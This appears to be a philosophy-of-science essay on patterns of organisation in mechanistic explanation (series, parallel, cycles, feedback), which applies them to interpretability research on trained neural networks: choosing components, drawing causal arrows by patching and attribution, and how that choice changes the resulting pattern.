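# Series, parallel, cycles and feedback: patterns of organisation in mechanistic explanation

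## Mechanisms, components and organisation

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what each part does and how the parts work together. Biologists and neuroscientists usually explain things this way rather than by citing laws of nature. As a rough measure of this, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (*Explanation*, 2005) searched the titles of journal articles for "mechanism" together with "protein synthesis" and found 302, while the same search with "law" found none. For much of the twentieth century, however, the standard view among philosophers of science was that to explain an event is to derive it from a law. In the 1990s a group of philosophers, most of them with ties to Chicago or Pittsburgh, finally tried to say exactly what a mechanism is.

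Mechanisms made of very different materials can share the same patterns of organisation. Parts may act one after another (series) or side by side (parallel), or a part's effects may return to it through a loop (a cycle, or feedback). Philosophers disagree about how much these patterns explain independently of the particular parts involved. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, whose internal wiring is set by automatic training, so there is no designer to ask about it.

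### What a mechanism is

Bechtel and Abrahamsen use the heart as their example. Its main parts are four chambers, which contract and relax, and four valves, which stop blood from running backwards. On each side, blood passes from an upper chamber through a valve into a lower chamber, then through another valve into an artery. Timing matters as much as layout. The upper chambers have to contract shortly before the lower ones, and a patch of tissue called the pacemaker sets the rhythm. Ventricular fibrillation destroys this organisation but leaves every part present and active. The muscle fibres of the lower chambers all keep contracting, but each at its own moment, so the heart moves almost no blood.

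Philosophers define mechanisms in different ways. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver 2000) defines a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised to be "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". Bechtel and Abrahamsen define it as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. They worried that a definition with a start and a finish keeps attention on linear processes. Stuart Glennan and others later reduced the definition to what the rival versions share. In this minimal definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon is a set of parts, with their activities and interactions, "organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon".

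The definition leaves out "regular" so that it covers a mechanism that runs only once, and "function" so that it covers the greenhouse effect, which traps heat near the Earth's surface but is not for anything. The resulting definition is vague, since "part", "interaction" and "responsible" can each be read strictly or loosely, and much of the later argument is over how strictly to read them.

A mechanism is always a mechanism *of* some phenomenon, and that phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. The heart makes a thumping sound as it pumps blood, for example. The sound contributes nothing to the pumping, so it isn't part of the mechanism of circulation, though a doctor explaining what a stethoscope picks up would start with it. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, define a component as a part whose activities contribute to the behaviour of the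 mechanism as a whole, so not every part of the system is a component. A component may also be a mechanism itself. A chamber of the heart pumps because of the way its muscle cells work together, and the heart in turn is one component of the circulatory system.

### How a system works and how it came about

"Responsible for" covers two relations. A *constitutive* explanation describes how a system's components, working together, make up the behaviour in question. An *etiological* explanation describes the earlier causes that brought something about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with episodic memory, the memory for particular events in one's own life. An explanation of how people encode such memories is constitutive and describes working parts and their arrangement. An explanation of how children come to have the capacity is etiological. It may mention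 the growth of the hippocampus (a brain region important for memory), but also the way parents talk with their children, which is not part of the adult's memory system.

Causes and parts are easy to confuse because one word often names both a process and its result. Povich and Craver give the example of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse (a junction between two nerve cells) after rapid, repeated stimulation. If the term means the strengthened synapse, then the early opening of a certain receptor is one of its causes. If it means the whole process from stimulation to strengthened synapse, then the opening is part of that process and so is not a cause of it.

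A good explanation of how a mechanism came about can leave unexplained how it works, and vice versa. Someone may know every stage in the development of the embryonic heart without knowing how the valves keep blood moving one way. For centuries, it was common to understand the valves but not the development. Similarly, saying that a circuit contains a feedback loop describes how the circuit works, and the description can be true whether evolution favoured the loop or it arose by accident.

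### Aggregates and organisation

Organisation is the most important part of the definition and the least explained. Writers usually explain it by contrast with an *aggregate*, a whole that is just the sum of its parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of the masses of its grains, with a mantle clock, whose parts have to be in the right places and move at the right times.

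The philosopher William Wimsatt turned this contrast into four tests. In the version in Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, one begins with a property of the whole and writes it as a function of the properties of the parts. For the mass of a pile of *n* grains the function is a plain sum:

*M* = *m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ

The property is aggregative if it survives all four changes below. Swapping corresponds to the rule that numbers can be added in any order, and regrouping corresponds to the rule that brackets can be placed anywhere in a sum without changing the total.

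| Test | Mass of a sandpile | Timekeeping of a clock |
|---|---|---|
| Swap or rearrange the parts | Same mass | A gear in the mainspring's place stops the clock |
| Add or remove parts | Mass rises or falls by the mass of those grains | Remove one wheel and timekeeping does not drop a little, it ends |
| Take the parts apart in groups and recombine them | Same mass, whatever the groups | Half a clock does not keep half the time, and the halves must go back together in one particular way |
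| Look for cooperation or inhibition among the parts | None: a grain's mass does not depend on its neighbours | The spring drives the gears, and the escapement holds them back tooth by tooth |

The tests apply to properties, not to things, so the same system can have some properties that pass and others that fail. The clock's mass, for example, passes all four tests. Wimsatt lists the stability of a rock pile among the failures, because the pile may slide if a stone is taken from the bottom, though swapping two identical stones is harmless. Calling a sandpile an aggregate is therefore imprecise, since its mass is aggregative but its steepness is not. The result can also depend on how the system is divided into parts. The tests overlap, with the swapping test tied to the regrouping test, and the test of changing the number of parts tied to the test for cooperation. Hardly any properties pass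 all four under every division. The clear cases are conserved quantities, such as mass and net electric charge. Even volume fails, because dissolved salt and water interact and take up less room together than apart.

Wimsatt uses a set of amplifiers to show how organisation can go unnoticed. Four ideal amplifiers that multiply a signal by 2, 3, 5 and 7 will together multiply it by 210 when connected in a chain, whatever their order or grouping. The total looks aggregative, even though it is a product, because the product becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale such as decibels. But suppose the 2 and the 3 form one branch and the 5 and the 7 another, with both branches receiving the same signal and their outputs added. The total is then 6 + 35 = 41, and swapping the 3 and the 5 changes it to 10 + 21 = 31. The amplifiers were interchangeable only because they were in a chain, an arrangement that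 nobody had thought to vary. Real amplifiers also distort weak and strong signals, so their order matters even in a chain.

A property can easily fail one of Wimsatt's tests, however. Povich and Craver observe that two toothpicks stacked crosswise can catapult a raisin, which neither can do alone. That is enough to make the whole more than the sum of its parts. Whether a lump of fissionable metal sustains a chain reaction depends on its size and shape, so this property fails some of the tests. Yet every atom in the lump does the same job as every other, and most people would hesitate to call the lump organised.

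Levy and Bechtel (2013) set a stricter condition in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*. They count a system as organised when its components make different contributions and these are integrated in a specific way, so that what one component achieves depends on particular others. The lump of metal lacks the division of labour, while a drawer full of clock parts has many different pieces but lacks the integration. Different *contributions* need not come from different *kinds* of part. The stones of an arch may be cut to one shape, but the stone at the top still does something that the stone at the foot does not. This matters for brains and artificial networks, where thousands of units may be built to the same plan and differ mainly in their connections.

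### Causal graphs and interventions

To compare the organisation of a heart with that of a brain circuit, one needs a way of writing it down that leaves out muscle and nerve. The standard tool is the *causal graph*: nodes stand for components (strictly, for what a component is doing, such as how fast a neuron fires), and an arrow from one node to another stands for direct influence. The textbook account of a chemical synapse, which Machamer and colleagues use as an example, becomes a short chain:

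transmitter released → transmitter binds to receptors → receiving cell's voltage changes

Whether a connection is direct depends on which nodes the graph includes. For example, transmitter molecules diffuse across a narrow gap between release and binding. A biologist interested in this step can give diffusion its own node, which replaces the single arrow with two. Any graph can be refined further, so two correct graphs of the same system can show different numbers of steps.

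Many mechanists follow the philosopher James Woodward in using *intervention* to decide when to draw an arrow from one component to another. On this account, one component influences another if changing the first, from outside and without affecting the second by some other route, would change the second. In a graph, each node has a rule that fixes its value from the nodes with arrows into it. To intervene on a node is to suspend its rule, set its value by hand and let the rest of the system run. This test separates causation from regular succession. A barometer falls before a storm and can be used to predict it, but a drop in air pressure causes both. Pushing the barometer's needle down would not produce a storm, while lowering the air pressure would affect both the needle and the weather.

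Machamer and colleagues hold a rival view, that an arrow should stand for a specific activity, such as binding or pushing, and that an arrow with no known activity behind it marks a gap in the explanation. An interventionist can accept the arrow as soon as the experiment succeeds and identify the activity later. Interventionist critics reply that one cannot tell from a list of activities which of them make a difference to the outcome. Both complaints seem fair, and in practice biologists want to know both what the activities are and which of them make a difference. The interventionist reading has an advantage for comparing patterns, though, because it gives an arrow the same meaning in a cell, a brain and a computer program.

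Interventions also help to decide which parts are components. Povich and Craver describe a test called mutual manipulability, under which a part is a component if one can change the behaviour of the whole by changing the part's activity, and vice versa. For example, a brain region passes the test if stimulating it changes memory and giving someone a memory task changes the region's activity. They regard passing the test as sufficient but not necessary for being a component. The walls around an engine's pistons do not change while it runs, and a part with a backup can be disabled with no visible effect, yet both may belong to the mechanism. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some critics think the test is incoherent. The worry is understandable, since a whole contains its parts and it is hard to see how one could act on the whole separately from them.

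A causal graph leaves out distances, sizes, speeds and the strength of each influence. Unless someone adds plus or minus signs, it also doesn't show whether an influence excites or suppresses. Levy and Bechtel count these omissions as a strength. They argue that scientists who want to know how the pattern of connections affects behaviour do well to drop the specifics and use tools such as graph theory to work out how anything connected in that way will behave.

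### The usual lists of patterns

The literature lists patterns of organisation but defines few of them. In their one sentence on the subject, Machamer and colleagues say that the stages of a mechanism form a line in the simplest case, but may also be "forks, joins, or cycles". They do not define any of the three, and the examples they then work through run from start to finish.

An article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives two lists of patterns. The first, under causal relations, contains feedforward, feedback, massive connectivity, modularity and small-world organisation (mostly local links, with any two nodes only a few steps apart). The second, under ways of arranging components, contains closed, open, feedforward, feedback and cascades. Only feedforward and feedback appear in both. The entries also differ in kind, since feedback needs only two or three nodes, whereas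 modularity and small-world organisation are features of a whole network, and a network can have either of them with or without feedback.

Neuroscience has a fuller catalogue. In Luo (2021), in *Architectures of Neuronal Circuits*, the neurobiologist Liqun Luo reviews wiring patterns that recur across brain regions and species. Stanford HAI's *Modeling AI on the Language of Brain Circuits and Architecture* (2021) reports Luo's comparison with language: neurons are letters, small circuit motifs are words, and larger architectures are sentences. The motifs, as Ribarič (2023), in *Detecting Early Cognitive Decline in Alzheimer's Disease*, lists them, are these:

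- feedforward excitation, in which each neuron makes the next more likely to fire;
- feedforward and feedback inhibition, in which an inhibitory neuron damps activity further along the path or back where the signal came from;
- lateral inhibition, in which active neurons damp their neighbours;
- mutual inhibition, in which neurons damp each other.

The architectures include topographic maps, where neighbouring neurons in one layer connect to neighbouring neurons in the next, and parallel pathways, such as those that handle colour and motion separately in the visual system. In "dimensionality expansion", a small set of inputs fans out to a much larger set of neurons, which makes slight differences between inputs easier to tell apart. Recurrent loops lead back to the neurons they started from, often by way of others. "Biased input–segregated output" describes groups of neurons that receive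 signals from similar regions but send their own to separate ones.

The catalogue is useful, and a biologist will recognise everything in it, but its names follow several principles at once. "Feedforward" and "feedback" describe the direction of the arrows, "inhibition" describes their sign, and "lateral" describes where the target lies in the tissue. A topographic map depends on physical position, which a causal graph does not record. Names and circuits therefore do not correspond one to one. *Mechanisms of competitive selection*, on how the brain picks one stimulus among several, avoids "lateral inhibition" and "mutual inhibition" because earlier studies had used both terms without making clear whether the inhibition was feedforward or feedback. This difference matters because, in computer models of attention, it determined whether the circuit could adjust its choices flexibly.

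The term "feedforward" is also used inconsistently. *A minimalist computational model of slice hippocampal circuitry based on Neuronify*, which presents a teaching model of the hippocampus, describes feedforward excitation simply as a signal passed onward. *Sequential addition of neuronal stem cell temporal cohorts generates a feed-forward circuit*, a study of fruit-fly larvae, requires a feedforward motif to include a neuron that reaches its target both directly and through an intermediary. A plain chain therefore fits the first description but not the second. The hippocampal paper also defines several of its seven motifs by their similarity to one another. It says that simple feedback inhibition acts on "an upstream neuron", and that delayed feedback inhibition is similar except that it acts on an upstream neuron, which does not distinguish the two. Readers who already know the circuits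 can work out the intended difference, but others cannot use the definition to classify a new case.

### The vocabulary of trained networks

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made of small, similar steps. The basic unit, called a *neuron* after the cell it loosely resembles, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function:

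*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant. A common choice for *f* replaces any negative sum with zero. The output *y* is the neuron's activity, or *activation*. A *layer* is a set of neurons at the same stage, and its outputs are inputs to later layers.

Programmers choose the number of layers and the form of the calculation, but the weights come from *training*. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a huge number of examples. One complete run from input to output is a *forward pass*, during which the weights stay fixed. Training is therefore part of the network's etiology, while a constitutive explanation concerns what happens in a forward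 pass.

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts text into short pieces, called tokens, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list is the *residual stream*, a running sum that every layer reads and adds to. If *x* is the list before a layer and *g*(*x*) is what the layer computes from it, the list afterwards is *x* + *g*(*x*). Because layers add to the sum rather than replace it, a late layer can use what an early layer contributed even if the layers in between do not. Besides ordinary neurons, the layers contain *attention heads*. For each token, an attention head identifies which other tokens are relevant and adds information from them to that token's list. In a sentence about Maria and her brother, a head might carry information from "Maria" to a later "she".

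Researchers can intervene on such a network more cleanly than on any brain, since they can read and overwrite every number in it and run the same input again. In *ablation* they remove or neutralise a component, for instance by setting its activity to zero or to its average value, and see how the output changes. In *patching* they replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher runs the sentence about France but overwrites the activity of one attention head with its activity on the sentence about Italy. If the answer shifts towards "Rome", it depends on information carried by that head. Both methods are interventions in Woodward's sense. Once researchers have decided what to count as a part of a trained network, these methods supply the evidence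 for drawing arrows between the parts.

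## What counts as a component in a trained network

Engineers specify a neural network's *architecture*, which consists of its layers, its neurons and the connections available between them. Training determines what each neuron responds to and which connections matter. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how these networks work, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Kästner and Crook conclude in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that a mechanistic explanation should describe the organisation that training produced, because the architecture alone explains little about how the network does its job.

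The architecture does limit which neurons can affect one another. During one forward pass of an ordinary transformer, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, and neurons within a layer do not affect one another. But the architecture permits far more connections than any one behaviour uses, and it doesn't group neurons by what they do.

Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and their colleagues first generated, for each neuron in the early layers, an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They sorted the neurons into families according to what these images contained, such as lines, curves or colour contrasts. Then they traced the connections of the curve neurons back towards the input. Detectors for small striped patches feed detectors for rough lines, which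 feed detectors for lines and slight curves, and these combine into curve detectors. To rule out that the neurons were responding to particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. One of them also set the weights of a blank network by hand with the same design, and it responded to test images much as the original did.

The curve circuit in InceptionV1 spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, puts the whole network at five to six million parameters, so the circuit is roughly one per cent of it. Nothing in the network's design separates the circuit from the rest. Unlike a clockmaker, who can say what a wheel is for, the engineers who built InceptionV1 could not have pointed to the curve circuit without searching for it. Researchers also had to search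 for components in CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not predicted this error, but researchers could explain it once they had found neurons that responded both to pictures and to text.

### The candidate units

Neurons are the obvious candidates, because the architecture already separates them. To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most, or generate an input that activates it strongly. The standard objection is that many neurons seem to be *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. If a neuron really mixes the two, researchers can't tell from an arrow leaving it in a diagram whether cats or cars are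 affecting the next layer.

The usual explanation is *superposition*. A layer with *n* neurons has only *n* directions of activity that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but it has many more that are almost perpendicular. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe the resulting hypothesis: a network gives each concept one of these directions and so represents more concepts than it has neurons. The price is some interference when two concepts occur together. On this view the right unit is a *feature*, a particular mixture of neuron activations. (Williams and colleagues complain that researchers also use "feature" for the thing in the input, such as the curve itself. Here it means the mixture inside the network.)

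To find features, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite a layer's activations **x** as a sum of fixed directions:

**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is the direction of one feature, each *f* is how active that feature is on the current input (zero or more), and *m* is usually larger than the number of neurons. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total activity:

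loss = ‖**x** − Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The penalty pushes most of the *f*'s to zero on any given input, so that a few features account for it. Rabiza describes an early success in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features. These included features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which units were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

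One problem is that the features depend on the researcher's choice of *m* and *λ*. With a larger *m*, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. Barez and colleagues list further failures, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training restarts from different random numbers. The usual summary scores can also look good for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

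In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe a problem that particularly affects causal graphs. A feature typically mixes a very large number of neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function to its input. Tracing influence from one feature to another through a layer requires accounting for all these neurons, which makes the circuit unmanageably large. They use a *transcoder*, a wider layer with few active units that learns to reproduce the original layer's output from the same input. Influence is easier to trace through the transcoder, but researchers must then check that the original layer works the same way.

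Attention heads, like neurons, are units defined by the network's architecture. Researchers usually find the important ones by ablating or patching each head in turn. This is practical because a transformer has far fewer heads than neurons, but a head is a rather coarse unit. The same head may carry different kinds of information on different texts. Each of its two operations, finding the relevant tokens and copying information from them, could also count as a component, and patching the head's whole output tests both at once.

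The last candidates are pieces of the weights. The idea is to write a table of weights *W* as a sum,

*W* = *W*₁ + *W*₂ + … + *W*ₖ

and to train the pieces so that each input needs only a few of them and the rest can go without changing the output. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published work of this kind in 2025 as *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*. A piece of the weights has a good claim to be a part, since it belongs to the machinery and exists whatever the input, whereas a feature is a pattern in the activity that the machinery produces. Against it, the procedure is expensive, and the early demonstrations used small networks in which researchers already knew the right answer. The result also depends on how heavily training penalises the use of many pieces, much as the features of a sparse autoencoder depend on *λ*.

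### The case for returning to neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata had helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous and now thinks it detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

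The blogger thezvi quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*. The essay explains neurons that look mixed mainly by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and develops related ones from it during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. It estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% remain unexplained.

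It is unclear how much of this is a discovery about networks and how much is a change of standard. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the most useful comparison, because it concerns a single model. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The network has not changed, so the rise must come from better tools or looser criteria. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, suspects looser criteria. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. This objection seems serious, because a patient enough search will find something in common between almost any two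 things. The V shape holds up fairly well against it, because it also predicts what the neuron will ignore.

Neurons, however, have independent support as components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and they used neurons to trace circuits from end to end. Even a neuron with several unrelated functions may be good enough for tracing circuits, which researchers often do one input at a time. If those functions are seldom active on the same input, as the superposition hypothesis supposes, an arrow from the neuron in a circuit diagram is usually unambiguous on any single input.

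A neuron with a clear meaning is not necessarily a component, just as the heart's thump is easy to recognise but does not help pump blood. A neuron is a component of a behaviour if it contributes to that behaviour, and a list of inputs that activate the neuron does not show that it does. Nanda also worries that neurons that each make sense alone may do something unexpected when they fire together, and finding this out requires knowing how they are connected.

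### Drawing the arrows

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can test a single arrow in a transformer. To find out whether A directly influences a later component B, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and records A's output on each, *a* and *a*′. The researcher then runs the first input again but puts *a*′ in place of *a* only in the sum that B reads. Every other component still reads *a*. If *m* is some measure of the final answer, such as how strongly the network prefers "Paris" to "Rome", then

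score(A → B) = *m*(B reads *a*′) − *m*(B reads *a*)

Replacing A's output everywhere would mix this direct influence with whatever reaches B through the components in between.

A thousand components, each able to affect every later one, would make about half a million pairs, and each pair needs its own run. Researchers therefore often estimate the scores with an *attribution* method:

score(A → B) ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) × slope

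Here the slope is how fast *m* changes as the value that B reads from A begins to change. A single backward calculation through the network gives the slope for every pair. Arora and colleagues trace their circuits with scores based on slopes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended work on graphs built from attribution scores.

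The estimate is exact only if the effect is linear. Suppose B is a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero, and its sum is −1. Patching A raises the sum by 3, to 2, so B's output goes from 0 to 2. But the slope at −1 is zero, so the estimated score is zero and the arrow is left out. Careful researchers use attribution to find likely arrows and patching to confirm them, but they can still miss real arrows whose estimated scores are too low.

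Almost every pair has a score that differs at least slightly from zero, so the researcher needs a cut-off below which to leave arrows out. Take three components with invented scores of 0.80 for A → B, 0.70 for B → C and 0.12 for A → C:

| Cut-off | Arrows that remain | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A → B, B → C, A → C | A chain with a second, direct route from A to C |
| 0.20 | A → B, B → C | Series |
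| 0.75 | A → B | A single step, with C left out |

The network is the same in all three rows. A cut-off can also hide a large effect that consists of many small ones. If a hundred components each influence C with a score of 0.01 and their effects add up, their combined effect is larger than that of any arrow in the table, yet even the lowest cut-off removes them all. For this reason, researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. A circuit that fails this test has certainly left something out, though more than one circuit may pass it. It also helps to draw the graph at several cut-offs, because a pattern that appears at only one of them is weak evidence about how the network is organised.

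### How the choice of components changes the pattern

Suppose that the arrows are beyond dispute and the graph is a plain chain:

A → B → C

Now treat A and C as a single unit, D. A researcher might do this because A and C are attention heads in different layers that do similar work. The arrow from A to B becomes an arrow from D to B, and the arrow from B to C becomes an arrow from B to D:

D → B → D

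The chain has become a cycle, although the network is the same. Similarly, suppose an editor commissions an article, a writer writes it and the editor prints it. The graph of this process has a cycle if each node is a person, but is a chain if each node is a task.

We can distinguish this cycle from one that influence can travel round by intervening on B. Changing B changes C, but the effect never returns to B, because C has no influence on A. B therefore does not affect itself, although it appears to in the merged graph. D does affect itself in a sense, since one part of it affects another through B. In general, merging one group of nodes in a graph without cycles creates a cycle exactly when some path leaves the group and later re-enters it. Merging two groups can create a cycle even when merging either one alone would not. For example, if A₁ influences B₁, and B₂ influences A₂, merging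 both the A's and the B's produces A → B → A.

Splitting a unit also changes the pattern. If Q in P → Q → R turns out to contain two successive stages, the finer graph is a longer series, P → Q₁ → Q₂ → R. If Q contains two parts that each take input from P and pass output to R without affecting each other, those parts are in parallel. Both happen in transformers. A layer of neurons drawn as one node splits into thousands of neurons in parallel. A block made of an attention layer followed by a neuron layer splits into two stages in series, but the residual stream also carries the attention layer's contribution around the neuron layer.

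The pattern can change even if the number of units stays the same. Suppose that two neurons simply pass on two inputs, so that *h*₁ = *u* and *h*₂ = *v*, and two outputs copy them, so that *y*₁ = *h*₁ and *y*₂ = *h*₂. The graph consists of two separate chains with four arrows in all. Someone who prefers features to neurons could describe the same layer by the sum *s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and the difference *d* = *h*₁ − *h*₂. Then

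*y*₁ = (*s* + *d*)/2  and  *y*₂ = (*s* − *d*)/2

There are now eight arrows, and *u* has two parallel routes to *y*₂, one through *s* and one through *d*. Raising *u* by 1 raises both *s* and *d* by 1, so the two routes cancel and *y*₂ changes by (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The arrows are still correct by the interventionist test, because setting *s* by hand and leaving *d* alone changes both outputs as the formulas predict.

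So whether a system contains a series, a parallel pair or a cycle depends on which components one chooses. The examples do not show that the pattern is arbitrary, because once the components are fixed, interventions determine the arrows between them, and a graph can be wrong. The merged graph, for example, is wrong if one takes it to mean that B affects itself. There can also be reasons to prefer one set of components. The graph of *h*₁ and *h*₂ needs half as many arrows. And if the layer replaces negative values with zero, it does so for each neuron separately, so what happens to *h*₁ does not depend on *h*₂, but what happens to *s* depends on *d*. This is a reason to treat the neurons, rather than *s* and *d*, as the natural units of the layer. There is no such reason to prefer one set of directions in the residual stream, where components only add to a running sum.

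Philosophers disagree about whether reasons like these always pick out a single best answer. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) think that a network contains one underlying explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers have to uncover. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could find them. On their account, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so getting the right outputs by different steps isn't enough. Williams and colleagues reject one true decomposition. They argue that biologists study organisms, organs and cells without having to decide which level is the real one, and that a decomposition should be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

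The layer-by-layer test is a good one, but it cannot settle this dispute, because the descriptions in terms of *s* and *d* and in terms of neurons both reproduce every activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, which would favour the graph with four arrows, and that seems right for this toy case. In a large network, however, the shortest descriptions of two behaviours may use different units, and then Williams and colleagues' pluralism looks more plausible.

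### Are trained networks mechanisms?

Some critics doubt that a trained network has components in the sense that mechanistic explanation requires. A mechanism has parts that make different contributions. If a network spreads each of its functions over thousands of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many functions, then no part seems to make a distinct contribution. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whom Rabiza quotes, makes the related point that a map of the subcomponents explains little if they are "tiny, simple, and numerous".

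Rabiza mainly defends networks as mechanisms against a different objection, that a network is an abstract calculation and a proper mechanism needs physical parts. Rabiza replies that one can explain a calculation by the roles of its parts and describe the hardware later, producing what philosophers call a mechanism sketch. For functions spread across many neurons, Rabiza proposes looking for larger units, such as circuits and patterns of activation, but concedes that this may not always work. A large network may be close to *non-decomposable*, meaning that what each part does depends so heavily on many others that studying it separately reveals little. The successes so far come from small models or small regions of larger ones. The transformer with 512 neurons had a single layer, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. Where decomposition fails,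 Rabiza suggests explaining the network by the overall shape of its connections, without assigning a role to each part.

Williams and colleagues do not address the objection directly, but their case against a single correct decomposition provides a reply. They accept that neurons and attention heads often fail to match functional roles. This counts against those units but leaves open whether other units would match better. If a thousand neurons each contribute a little to detecting a curve, the group may have a distinct function even if the individual neurons do not. Similarly, the work of a heart chamber is spread over a great many cells, but hardly anyone would deny that the chamber is a component.

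The reply works only if the group's contribution is reasonably stable. We must be able to say what the group does, intervene on it as a unit, and find that it does much the same across the inputs in question. Otherwise "some large set of neurons is responsible" would be true of every network and would explain nothing. The hand-built copy is strong evidence that the curve circuit meets this condition. Some behaviours of a large language model may have no such circuit, and a network could well be a mechanism for some of the things it does and close to non-decomposable for others.

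## Series

Two components are in series, in the everyday sense, when one works on what the other produces. A mill grinds grain into flour, and a bakery turns the flour into bread. This description is too loose for hard cases because it allows the first component to affect the second by another route. If the mill also sells the bakery electricity for its ovens, a breakdown at the mill can spoil the bread even when the bakery has plenty of flour.

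In a true series, the first component affects the outcome only by way of the second, and we can test for this by intervening. A and B are in series for an outcome C, in that order, if

- changing A changes B, and through it C; and
- when we hold B fixed, at any value, changing A no longer changes C.

Statisticians call B a *mediator*, so this is a mediation test. It is closely related to Woodward's definition of a direct cause. As stated in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while all other variables stay fixed. In a series, A is an indirect cause of C, at least in a graph that includes B.

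Electricians say that two switches on the same wire to a lamp are in series, because the current passes through one and then the other, but the words "at any value" exclude this case. If we hold the second switch open, the first makes no difference to the lamp, which looks like a series. But if we hold the second switch closed, the first turns the lamp on and off, and flipping one switch never moves the other. Each switch therefore has its own arrow to the lamp in a causal graph.

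Whether two parts are in series depends on the outcome. The mill and the bakery may be in series for the bread but not for the noise in the street. A series can also be partial. Suppose *B* = 3*A* and *C* = 2*B* + *A*. Raising *A* by 1 raises *C* by 7, but only by 1 if we hold *B* fixed, so six-sevenths of *A*'s effect goes through *B*. When effects aren't additive, this share can depend on the value at which we hold *B*.

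The order in a series is causal, and order in time or space is a poor guide to it. The philosopher Lauren Ross argues in *Explanation in Biology* that what counts as upstream in a biological pathway depends on causes rather than timing. We see lightning before we hear thunder, but blocking out the flash would not silence the thunder. The stations on a busy assembly line all work at the same time, yet they are in series for any one car. In glycolysis, cells break glucose down to pyruvate in ten steps. The enzymes drift about in the same fluid, and the steps are in order because each enzyme acts on what the previous one made.

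### Gains, reliability and speed

If *B* = *g*(*A*) and *C* = *h*(*B*), then *C* = *h*(*g*(*A*)), and for small changes the effects multiply:

effect of A on C = (effect of A on B) × (effect of B on C)

Ross gives the example of an enzyme that produces ten units of a second enzyme, each of which produces ten units of a third, for an overall gain of 10 × 10 = 100. Losses also multiply, so five steps that each pass on half of the signal they receive together pass on 1/32 of it, or about 3%. Signs multiply as well, so if A suppresses B and B suppresses C, raising A raises C. A later step cannot recover information that an earlier one has lost. If B can take only two values, C can distinguish at most two states of A, however finely A varies.

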